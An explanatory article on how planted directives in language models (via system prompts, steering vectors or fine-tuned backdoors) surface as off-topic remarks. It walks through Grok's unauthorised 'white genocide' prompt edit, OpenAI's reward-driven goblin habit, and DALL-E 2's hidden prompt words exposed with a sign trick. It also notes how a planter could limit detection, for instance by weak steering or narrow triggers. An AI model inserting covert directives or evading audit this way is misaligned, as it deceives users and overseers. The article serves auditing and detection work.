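# Off-topic intrusion of a planted directive as a sign that a language model has been tampered with

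## What is off-topic intrusion, and what might it reveal?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long red lentils need to simmer. The chatbot says fifteen to twenty minutes is enough, advises adding salt near the end, and then remarks that the proposed northern canal would bring jobs to the region. The user had not mentioned the canal, and it has nothing to do with lentils. This example is fictional, but public chatbots have given very similar replies.

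An off-topic intrusion occurs when the subject of a planted directive comes up in a context where it isn't relevant. A planted directive is an instruction or disposition that someone has put into a language model without its users' knowledge, such as an instruction to speak well of a particular canal. It may be a sign of tampering, meaning a change to a model or its prompt that the people responsible for it did not authorise or do not know about. If hidden directives tend to show up in unrelated conversations, such as one about lentils, an auditor could find them without knowing in advance what to look for. How often intrusions happen, and how much they prove, depends partly on where the directive is placed and what its author wanted it to do.

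### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token (usually by a weighted draw), adds it to the end of the text and starts again. A reply of 300 tokens is 300 rounds of this. Researchers call the scores logits, and the usual conversion into probabilities is

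$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

The model turns incoming text into logits through many layers of arithmetic. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are its activations, and researchers can often use them to tell what a passage is about. The arithmetic also depends on a much larger set of numbers, the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. Activations change with every sentence, but the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next until somebody trains the model further.

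### Where a directive can sit

The easiest place to plant a directive is the prompt. Most chatbots receive a system prompt before the user's first message. This is text from the operator, usually unseen by the user, that tells the model how to behave. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a US government catalogue of attacks on AI systems, that this text may be trusted more than other input. Anyone with access to the file can plant a line there without any skill in machine learning. The line takes effect at once and lasts until somebody deletes it. While it is there, the model continues from it as from any other text, so it can influence every reply, including replies to questions the planter never thought about.

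Someone who controls the computer on which the model runs can alter its activations while it writes, without changing the prompt. The usual tool is a steering vector, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. At a chosen layer, software replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes one way to find $v$, which is to run pairs of contrasting prompts through the model and average the difference between their activations. The weights never change, so switching the vector off restores the original model. A vector chosen for one behaviour may also shift many others, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) focuses on predicting those shifts.

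Anthropic gave the best-known public demonstration of off-topic intrusion in May 2024. Its researchers had found a pattern inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at any mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. They increased the pattern's strength and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

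The third place a directive can be planted is the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and narrow fine-tuning uses data that all concern one subject or show one behaviour. A directive planted this way is in every copy of the model, and there is no line of text to find and no vector to switch off. It can also be conditional, as in a backdoor, which is trained behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In a 2026 account of its work on detecting backdoors, Microsoft compares one to a learned rule of the form "if you see this phrase, do this". It adds that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, which is why they are nicknamed sleeper agents. Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users would become suspicious. Near-miss prompts, which resemble a trigger in wording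 or meaning without being it, complicate the planter's job because, as Microsoft found, a fragment of the trigger often sets off the behaviour.

Researchers seldom get to examine real tampering, so they test detection methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known hidden behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) worked with 33 of these in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Several had learned false facts about baking cakes from synthetic documents, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Many detection methods also need a reference model for comparison, one that the auditor believes to be clean.

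### Where its subject can show

The subject of a planted directive can appear in a model's activations, in its next-token probabilities or in the text it writes. The activations produce logits, which are converted into probabilities, and the model's text is sampled from those probabilities. A word can therefore become much more probable and still never appear in the text.

Suppose that the token "canal" has a probability of one in a million at each step of a lentil recipe, and that a planted directive adds 3 to its logit at every step. That multiplies the probability by about 20, to one in 50,000. In replies of 300 tokens, the word now appears in roughly one reply in 170, up from one in 3,300. Someone who reads fifty replies will probably notice nothing odd, but if they can compare the logits with those of a reference model, they will find the token raised by 3 at every position of the first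 reply.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, built a detection method on this comparison. For each token $v$ and context $x$ they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

on ordinary web text, then count which tokens appear most often among the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on cake baking, they suggest, may favour the token "cake" even where the passage has nothing to do with food.

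A model's activations on unrelated text can also reveal the subject of its training. Minder and colleagues compared the activations of their model organisms with those of the original models on the first few tokens of random web pages. They then had a language model investigate what each organism's training had been about. When the investigator could only chat with the organisms, asking up to 50 questions, it identified the broad subject for 39% of them. With the activation comparisons and only five questions, it identified the subject for 91%. Minder and colleagues suspect that very narrow training exaggerates this gap, because mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace in the activations.

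Anyone with an account can read a chatbot's replies, but logits are available only if the provider exposes them, and activations only to someone who can run the model. An outside auditor may therefore have only the text to examine, and a subtle directive is easiest to miss there.

### Ordered mention and unintended spread

The canal remark to the lentil cook could have come from either of two directives. If the planter told the model to praise the canal in every answer, the remark is an ordered mention. If the planter told the model to favour the canal when users ask about an upcoming referendum, and hoped that nobody would notice, the remark is a leak, because a directive meant for some contexts has spread to others. Only the leak exposes something the planter wanted hidden, since a directive to praise the canal everywhere is already visible in every answer. The Golden Gate model was a case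 of ordered mention, since Anthropic strengthened the model's representation of the bridge in every conversation and announced that it had done so.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) offers a way to measure the difference. Let $r$ be the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour, and $r_c$ the share on counterfactual prompts that lack the trigger. A well-hidden directive has a high $r$ and an $r_c$ no higher than a clean model's. An order to mention the subject everywhere makes both high. When a directive spreads, $r_c$ is higher than its author intended, and in the extreme case the model produces the target output with or without the trigger.

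The most fully documented case of a trained habit spreading beyond its original context came from a training accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that grew over several generations of the company's models. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, set by a system prompt, and the reward signal used to train it happened to favour answers that mentioned creatures. OpenAI applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Some of the remaining third must have been legitimate, such as those in conversations about fantasy novels. But during training, creature mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it, which is hard to explain except as the habit transferring from one setting to the other. Answers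 containing the habit also ended up in later training data. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

A behaviour can also appear outside its intended context when researchers have deliberately tried to confine it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tried to limit misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what people want from the model, to prompts containing an invented token. They then left the token out and gave the model system prompts that resembled the training context, such as one telling it that it was in "quarantine mode". Every such prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers.

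Still, a planted directive does not always spread into off-topic text. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes small models trained to show a quirk only on certain topics. On 1,000 general prompts, the directly trained models showed the quirk at most 1.0% of the time, which an auditor could easily put down to chance. Spread seems to depend partly on how unusual the directive's intended context is. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) covers four behaviours in two models, and a fine-tuned behaviour generally spread less the further its training context was from the model's default persona, which is how the model behaves when nobody has assigned it a role. This relationship can be used to rank contexts, but not to predict how far a given behaviour will spread. If it holds more widely, a careful planter would tie the directive to an unusual context to limit its spread.

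Something other than the subject of the training may also spread to unrelated responses. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites two experiments by Betley and colleagues. Models fine-tuned on insecure code became broadly misaligned on prompts unrelated to coding, and models fine-tuned on outdated bird names began to act as if they were from the nineteenth century in other contexts too. An auditor who watched only for stray remarks about code or birds could miss both changes.

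### From a stray remark to tampering

An auditor sees only an off-topic mention. Calling it an intrusion implies that a planted directive caused it, and calling the directive tampering implies that the people responsible for the model did not authorise it or do not know about it. These are separate inferences, and either could be wrong.

An off-topic mention may not come from a planted directive. In an effect known as semantic leakage, an unrelated concept in the user's prompt biases what the model writes. If the lentil cook had mentioned living on a houseboat, for example, that would be enough to explain the canal. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) extends the idea from concepts to mood, showing that emotionally charged but irrelevant additions to a prompt also shift the output.

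A directive may be legitimate. Operators routinely write instructions that users never see, and a supermarket's chatbot that recommends the supermarket's own lentils may be following an authorised one. Hidden dispositions can also arise without anyone intending them. OpenAI authorised the training that produced the goblins but did not foresee the result. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a harder case for auditors, in which a model learns bad behaviour incidentally from its training data but, as with a backdoor, shows it only in a particular context. Finding the behaviour and even its trigger would not show that anyone had planted it.

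Sometimes both inferences hold. When xAI's chatbot Grok answered questions about baseball in May 2025 with commentary on violence against white South African farmers, the company, as Cheddar reported, blamed an "unauthorized modification". For a mention whose history nobody knows, the two uncertainties multiply:

$$P(\text{tampering} \mid \text{mention}) = P(\text{directive} \mid \text{mention}) \times P(\text{tampering} \mid \text{directive, mention})$$

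where "tampering" means tampering by way of the directive. If six in ten off-topic mentions had a planted directive behind them, and two in ten of those directives were the work of tampering, a stray remark about a canal would point to tampering about one time in eight.

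## What happened when public chatbots kept raising a subject nobody had asked about?

The clearest public case of off-topic remarks exposing tampering is Grok's in May 2025, because xAI admitted that somebody had changed the chatbot's prompt without permission. In most other well-known cases of off-topic remarks, nobody is known to have broken a rule.

### Grok and South Africa

Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a public thread to ask it a question, and it replies publicly. On Wednesday 14 May, many of its replies brought up "white genocide" when users had asked about something else. This is the claim that white farmers in South Africa are the victims of a campaign of racial killing, which journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed, as VentureBeat noted. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that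 one user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, another had asked for a baseball player's salary history, and a third had asked for more information about a wrestling match.

Grok often addressed the user's question before turning to South Africa. Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on 'white genocide' in South Africa* (2025) quotes the reply about HBO, which answered the question, then discussed farm attacks and ended "I remain skeptical of both narratives". Thompson (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*, describes a reply to a user who asked whether the US politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. Grok gave an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy, then said it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real". The subject therefore recurred more consistently than any opinion about it. When users complained,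 Grok would apologise and then return immediately to South Africa, as one would expect if a line in the system prompt were responsible.

Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and Gizmodo and CNBC then confirmed it independently. Nobody outside xAI knows what share of replies were off-topic. NBC News counted more than 20 such replies to unrelated questions, according to The Daily Beast, while VentureBeat wrote of "nearly every thread". The behaviour stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of the replies, so a later count would not establish the share.

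Outside experts guessed where the change was before xAI said anything. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quoted the computer scientist Matthew Guzdial, who thought that someone was adding text about white genocide in front of whatever users typed. According to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, he reasoned that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. He was right about the prompt, but only his second reason holds up well. Golden Gate Claude brought up its bridge in unrelated conversations without any line in its prompt, and OpenAI's goblins came from the weights.

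xAI's explanation arrived late on Thursday, after the company had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, the company said, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot, directing it to give "a specific response on a political topic". Whoever did it had got around the normal review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees couldn't edit them without review, and to set up a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock. It did not name the person or explain how the edit had got past review, and it never released the altered text.

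### What the altered prompt may have said

The only candidate for the missing text came from Grok. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, shared an exchange in which the chatbot produced what it called its verbatim instructions. The text, as Futurism printed it, directed Grok to accept the white genocide narrative as real, acknowledge that the issue was complex, and make sure its responses reflected this perspective "even if the query is unrelated".

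There are good reasons to distrust Grok's account of its instructions. Language models often make things up, and Grok gave other users different accounts. When CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered no, and its explanation to another user mentioned a glitch. Grok can also read posts on X, and in one conversation it cited users' posts and press reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. It could have assembled a plausible instruction from other people's guesses.

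On the other hand, a model can copy out its system prompt, because the prompt is part of its input, and Grok seems to have done so a few months earlier. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that in February 2025 Grok told users it had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, then confirmed that an employee had made an unapproved change to the prompt. The text Tufekci obtained is therefore plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

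If that account is accurate, Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball because someone had told it to raise the subject. The instruction to acknowledge complexity would also explain why so many of the replies hedged. The incident would then show that a model often obeys a clumsy instruction, but it would not be evidence that a directive confined to one topic spills into others.

Grok may instead have invented the clause about unrelated queries. An article in the AI Incident Database offers an explanation that doesn't need the clause. If engineers had told Grok to lend weight to the narrative, or had fed it false information that the violence was real, that alone might have tainted its answers to other questions. The off-topic replies would then be an unintended leak, which would be much more encouraging for auditors. xAI's phrase about a specific response on a political topic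 fits either explanation. The February edit is some evidence against a leak, since it dealt with one topic and no reports describe it surfacing in conversations about other things. But the comparison is weak, because that edit told Grok to leave something out and so gave it nothing to bring up.

The edit may also have changed answers unrelated to South Africa. On 15 May, Grok expressed doubt about the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, on the grounds that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Anyone checking Grok's answers only for mentions of South Africa would have missed this one. xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. The Decoder suggests that the prompt had told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general, but this too rests on Grok's own account of its instructions.

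### The goblins

OpenAI took months to explain why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time.

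Mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI connected them with the Nerdy personality and its 66.7% of goblin mentions from 2.5% of responses. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives its rate relative to the average, and the ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

On average, a Nerdy response thus contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as a response from the rest of ChatGPT. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for "playful use of language" and people who choose such a personality may well talk about fantasy more often. But the concentration was evidence against one innocent explanation, that the model was picking up an internet trend, because a trend should have spread more evenly.

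OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model produces answers and a reward signal scores them. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This explained the habit under the Nerdy prompt, but not why it also appeared in answers without that prompt.

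That spread is easy to overlook because the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in both settings, so the ratio between them barely changed. Suppose there is one goblin in every 10,000 ordinary answers and 78 in every 10,000 Nerdy ones. If both rates triple, the ratio is still 78 to 1. An auditor comparing the two settings within a single release could easily conclude that the habit was confined to the Nerdy personality. Comparing ordinary answers from one release to the next would show that it had spread.

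A feedback loop probably strengthened the habit. Some of the playful answers that earned a high reward mentioned a creature, so the model mentioned creatures more often during training. OpenAI reused some of the model's output in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, and this made the model even more likely to use those words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

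OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Based on the figures above, reducing the rate of goblin mentions in Nerdy responses to the rate in other responses would cut total mentions by about two thirds, and OpenAI did see a drop in its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted its wording, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for cases where the creature is unambiguously relevant. An instruction like this can keep the words out of the text without removing the disposition from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex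 without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

### Why one took hours and the other months

Readers could tell from a single reply that something had changed in Grok, because a normal chatbot almost never follows a baseball player's salary with a discussion of South African farm murders. One "little goblin" in a metaphor could be harmless, as OpenAI put it, even charming, so that problem could be found only by counting goblins across a lot of text. If the normal rate were one goblin in 10,000 answers, somebody who read that many after a 175% rise would expect to find two or three, which could easily be luck. In 100,000 answers they would expect 27 or 28 instead of 10, which is hard to dismiss.

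The two intrusions also looked different. Grok wrote a short essay with its own arguments, often after the answer, as if it were responding to a second question. The goblins were single words in sentences that were otherwise about the user's subject. This difference may reflect their causes, since the Grok edit was a written instruction about a political position, whereas the reward favoured whole answers that happened to contain certain words. Two incidents aren't enough to establish a rule, and someone planting a directive who controls the prompt could ask for a single word as easily as an essay.

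The accident left far better evidence of its cause than the tampering did. OpenAI could search its training runs, compare rewards and publish what it found. xAI presumably knew exactly which lines had changed, but it described them in one vague phrase. Outsiders could tell from Grok's replies that something was wrong and could reasonably guess that the problem was in the prompt, but they could not tell whether the edit was authorised until the company told them. The suddenness of the change hinted at an unauthorised edit, but a company's own decision can take effect just as suddenly.

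### Words on DALL-E 2's signs

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had been producing mostly images of white people. On 18 July 2022, the company announced a "new technique" to make its pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI did not say what this was, but said it used the technique at the system level whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. The company reported that users in its internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique.

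Users detected the added words by giving DALL-E 2 unfinished sentences. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that on the day of the announcement, a Twitter user named Andy Baio entered only "a sign that spells". The resulting images showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes a similar test by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. His prompt, "a person holding a sign that says", produced an image of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A variant asking for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE".

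This happened because OpenAI's software was adding words to the end of some prompts. If a user asks for a picture of a firefighter, an added "female" changes who appears in the picture, and the user can't tell that the word was added. If the prompt ends with "a sign that says", the same word appears on the sign. Baio and Zhang had left a blank where the hidden text would be added. Chance was an unlikely explanation, because generated images rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt, Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist.

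An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population. This was a planted directive, since users didn't know about it, but it wasn't tampering. Offert and Phan complained that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". OpenAI was more open about the successor. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* states that the company tuned ChatGPT to rewrite users' prompts with more diverse descriptions of people.

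The sign trick is much stronger evidence than a stray remark, because the user chooses where the hidden words should appear and can repeat the test. But it worked only because OpenAI's software put short descriptive words directly after the user's text. A chatbot's system prompt comes before the user's message and usually consists of whole instructions, so an unfinished sentence can't expose it as directly.

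### Two later cases with less certain causes

In January 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audited the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek with questions based on ten false stories. Fortune (2025) reports that for three of the ten, the chatbot gave the Chinese government's position although the question had nothing to do with China. ThePrint reports that one of the three concerned the crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight. NewsGuard attributed the answers to the influence of Chinese information policy, which is plausible, but the audit could not establish whether the habit came from a system prompt, from fine-tuning or from the model's training text. The Chinese government's position was also less off-topic here than South Africa is in a conversation about baseball, since a government may well have a position on an air disaster. Ten stories are too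 few to show how common the behaviour was.

In March 2026, the developer Zach Manson used Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, to correct typos in a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code). Copilot corrected them and added a tip recommending the productivity tool Raycast. heise reports that a search found the same tip in about 11,000 pull requests, and that Raycast had apparently not paid for it. People suspected advertising. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, blamed a "programming logic issue". GitHub switched the tips off.

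The language model may not have written the tip. The same wording appeared in thousands of places, with a hidden comment in the page's code that labelled it as the start of Copilot's "tips". Ordinary software seems to have inserted a prepared block, since a model asked to recommend Raycast would normally vary its phrasing. If so, an auditor would have found nothing by examining the model's weights or activations. Auditors should check whether the off-topic passage is identical every time before they look for a directive.

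### Does publishing the system prompt help?

xAI's most visible remedy was to put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change. SpaceXAI, as the company's page there now calls it, still lists the collection. Publication would certainly expose an odd instruction that the company had approved. It works less well against tampering, because someone who edits the live prompt behind the company's back has no reason to update the public copy.

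A second Grok incident exposed this weakness within two months. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and references to Nazism, some of them unprompted (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). xAI traced the behaviour to an update in the code that fed the chatbot, which was active for 16 hours and, NDTV reports, had nothing to do with the underlying language model. The instructions it blamed included one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public collection by hand, and he urged it to automate the updates. Automatic updates would fix much of the problem if they copied the text the model actually received.

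The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared five developers in November 2025 and found that xAI and Anthropic published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish them for their frontier systems. Anthropic's commitment to publish did not cover its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, and the published text omitted descriptions of the model's tools.

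Even a complete and accurate prompt does not show what is in a model's weights. The Decoder refers to tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as fine-tuning. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about those controls as well.

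Sometimes, though, a published prompt gives a clue to what is in the weights. OpenAI had released the code for Codex's command-line version, and Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that the accompanying files contained what looked like the whole system prompt for GPT-5.5, including the ban on mentioning creatures. A company has little reason to forbid a coding assistant from mentioning pigeons unless the assistant has been mentioning them. Willison quoted the ban on 28 April 2026, and OpenAI published its account of the goblins the next day.

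## Why does steering a model toward a concept put that concept into unrelated answers?

A steering vector brings its concept into unrelated answers because the software adds it to the model's activations at every token, whatever the user has asked. How often the concept appears in the text depends largely on how strongly the vector is added. Someone who applies the vector only to chosen inputs can prevent most of the intrusions. The vector is not part of the system prompt, so a company that publishes the prompt does not reveal it.

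### An addition that ignores the question

To make a vector for canals, someone could take a model's average activations on texts about canals and subtract its average on other texts:

$$v = \mu_{\text{canal}} - \mu_{\text{other}}$$

Researchers can also subtract a model's original activations from those of a fine-tuned version, which gives a vector for the subject of the fine-tuning. Either way, the software then replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at every token, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the experiments in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, this included the tokens in the user's question as well as the reply, so the software would add the canal vector even to the activations for the words "red lentils".

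Nothing in $\alpha v$ depends on what the user asked. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out the consequences in a simplified model where a single matrix $W$ turns activations into logits. Steering then gives

$$W(h + \alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

The first term, $Wh$, is the ordinary logits, which depend on the question. The second shifts each token's logit by a fixed amount, whether the answer is a lentil recipe or a history of shipping. It raises the logits of words that are more common in the canal texts than in the others, and lowers the rest. In a real model, more layers and a normalisation step follow the steered layer, so the shift varies somewhat with the context, but the added vector still affects the output.

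A small adjustment at every token can have a large effect on a whole reply. Suppose "canal" has a probability of 0.0001 at each step, and steering raises its logit by 4. Its odds grow by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, which brings the probability to about 0.0054. In a reply of 200 tokens, the chance of at least one mention rises from

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{200} \approx 2\% \quad \text{to} \quad 1 - (1 - 0.0054)^{200} \approx 66\%$$

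The word is still very unlikely at any given step, yet it turns up in two thirds of the answers.

This calculation treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't. "Canal" is almost impossible in the middle of "fifteen to twenty minutes" and much more likely after "this reminds me of the". Once the reply has mentioned a canal, the model continues from text that includes the word, so a second mention becomes more likely. Some models also return to the question partway through a steered reply. Real mentions would therefore cluster in some answers and be missing from others.

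### Golden Gate Claude and its successors

Anthropic built Golden Gate Claude in May 2024 using dictionary learning, which doesn't require a collection of texts about the target concept. The technique finds a large number of directions in a model's activations, called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers label features by looking at what activates them. Anthropic reported that when it turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, most of the model's replies began to mention the bridge. When asked for a love story, the model wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to describe the bridge.

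These replies still answered the questions, unlike Grok's remarks about South Africa, which read like the answer to a second question. Users had asked for something to buy, a pair of lovers and an appearance, and the model used the bridge for each. The equation suggests that this happens because steering adds to the ordinary logits without replacing them. At moderate strength, the concept should therefore appear first where the question already allows it. However, Anthropic published only a few examples and did not report how many replies went off topic.

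Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found steering less precise than the company had suggested when it called the earlier change "precise" and "surgical". Researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political views in the same model and gave it multiple-choice tests. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering a feature about immigration changed them by 3.9%.

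The researchers identified each feature by the text that activates it, which may not match the effect of strengthening it. An auditor who noticed that a model had become more hostile to immigration might therefore look for a directive about immigration and find none. However, the study used multiple-choice tests, which can't show whether the model would have raised the subject unprompted, so it measured changed opinions, not off-topic mentions.

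### From no visible effect to nonsense

Weak steering may leave no visible trace. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength $\alpha$ grows. They found mostly the same shape when they steered real models and had another model judge whether the concept was present in the replies. On the flat early part of the curve, the concept's words are already becoming more likely but are still too rare for a reader to notice, so only a comparison of logits would reveal the steering.

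Weak steering also does little harm to the rest of the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small, while in their simplified model the adjustment to the logits grows with $\alpha$. Halving the strength halves the push toward canals but cuts the added error to about a quarter. An auditor who looks for a drop in quality will therefore probably miss weak steering.

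At higher steering strengths, answers begin to lose relevance to the question. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours, from double spacing to talking like a pirate or imitating Marie Curie, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They built a vector for each behaviour, applied it at one layer at strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models told to adopt the behaviour in their prompts. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

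Those averages probably make steering look worse than it would at a carefully chosen strength, because they include trials at the highest strengths, where relevance and coherence fell almost to zero. The relevance score is also lowered by any digression or invented fact, so a score of 44 doesn't mean that more than half the answers mentioned pirates. The curves show that as strength increased, the behaviour became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while relevance fell throughout. A recognisable intrusion, with a clear subject in a readable answer, is therefore most likely in a middle range of strengths.

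Beyond that range, the question no longer affects the answer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as $\alpha$ grows very large, a transformer's logits approach values that depend only on the vector. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "algebra" and "Pythagorean" under a mathematics vector, and "ecstatic" and "laughter" under a joy vector, regardless of the prompt. Sometimes the most likely tokens were punctuation instead, which may be one reason Bas and Novak saw the steered behaviours fade.

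Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, ran a test closer to the lentil example. They steered models toward 60 concepts, such as carrots and socks, and gave the models 100 prompts unrelated to any of the concepts, such as "Describe a place" and "Tell a story". They drew 1,000 continuations for each combination of concept, method and model. Whenever steering brought in the concept, the text became less fluent and followed the prompt less well. One model steered toward carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over.

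Researchers often check that steered text is still fluent by measuring its perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model. This check would miss a loop about carrots, because repetitive text is highly predictable and so has low perplexity. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and judged fluency. The share of distinct words in a text, which is much easier to compute, had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency.

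They also found that steering had little effect on instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in following users' requests. These models kept answering the prompt and mentioned the concept barely more often than without steering. Public chatbots are instruction-tuned, but not all of them resist steering. It worked on Golden Gate Claude, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports strong effects from several steering methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models. The outcome seems to depend on the method and the model.

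### How the model loses track of the question

Extra probability for canal words explains why a canal appears, but it doesn't fully explain why the rest of the answer gets worse. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, looked for a cause in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. The current token has a vector called a query, every available token has one called a key, and the model attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Luo and colleagues studied a form of steering that adds a vector $r$ to the queries. This changes the score of token $j$ by

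$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda \, (r \cdot k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength, $k_j$ is the token's key and $d$ is the length of these vectors. If $\delta_j$ were the same for every token, attention would not change at all. Because the keys differ, some tokens gain attention at the expense of others.

In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of the attention. Steering shifted attention from these to less informative tokens, and stronger steering shifted more of it. When answering the lentil cook, the model might therefore draw less on "red lentils" and "simmer".

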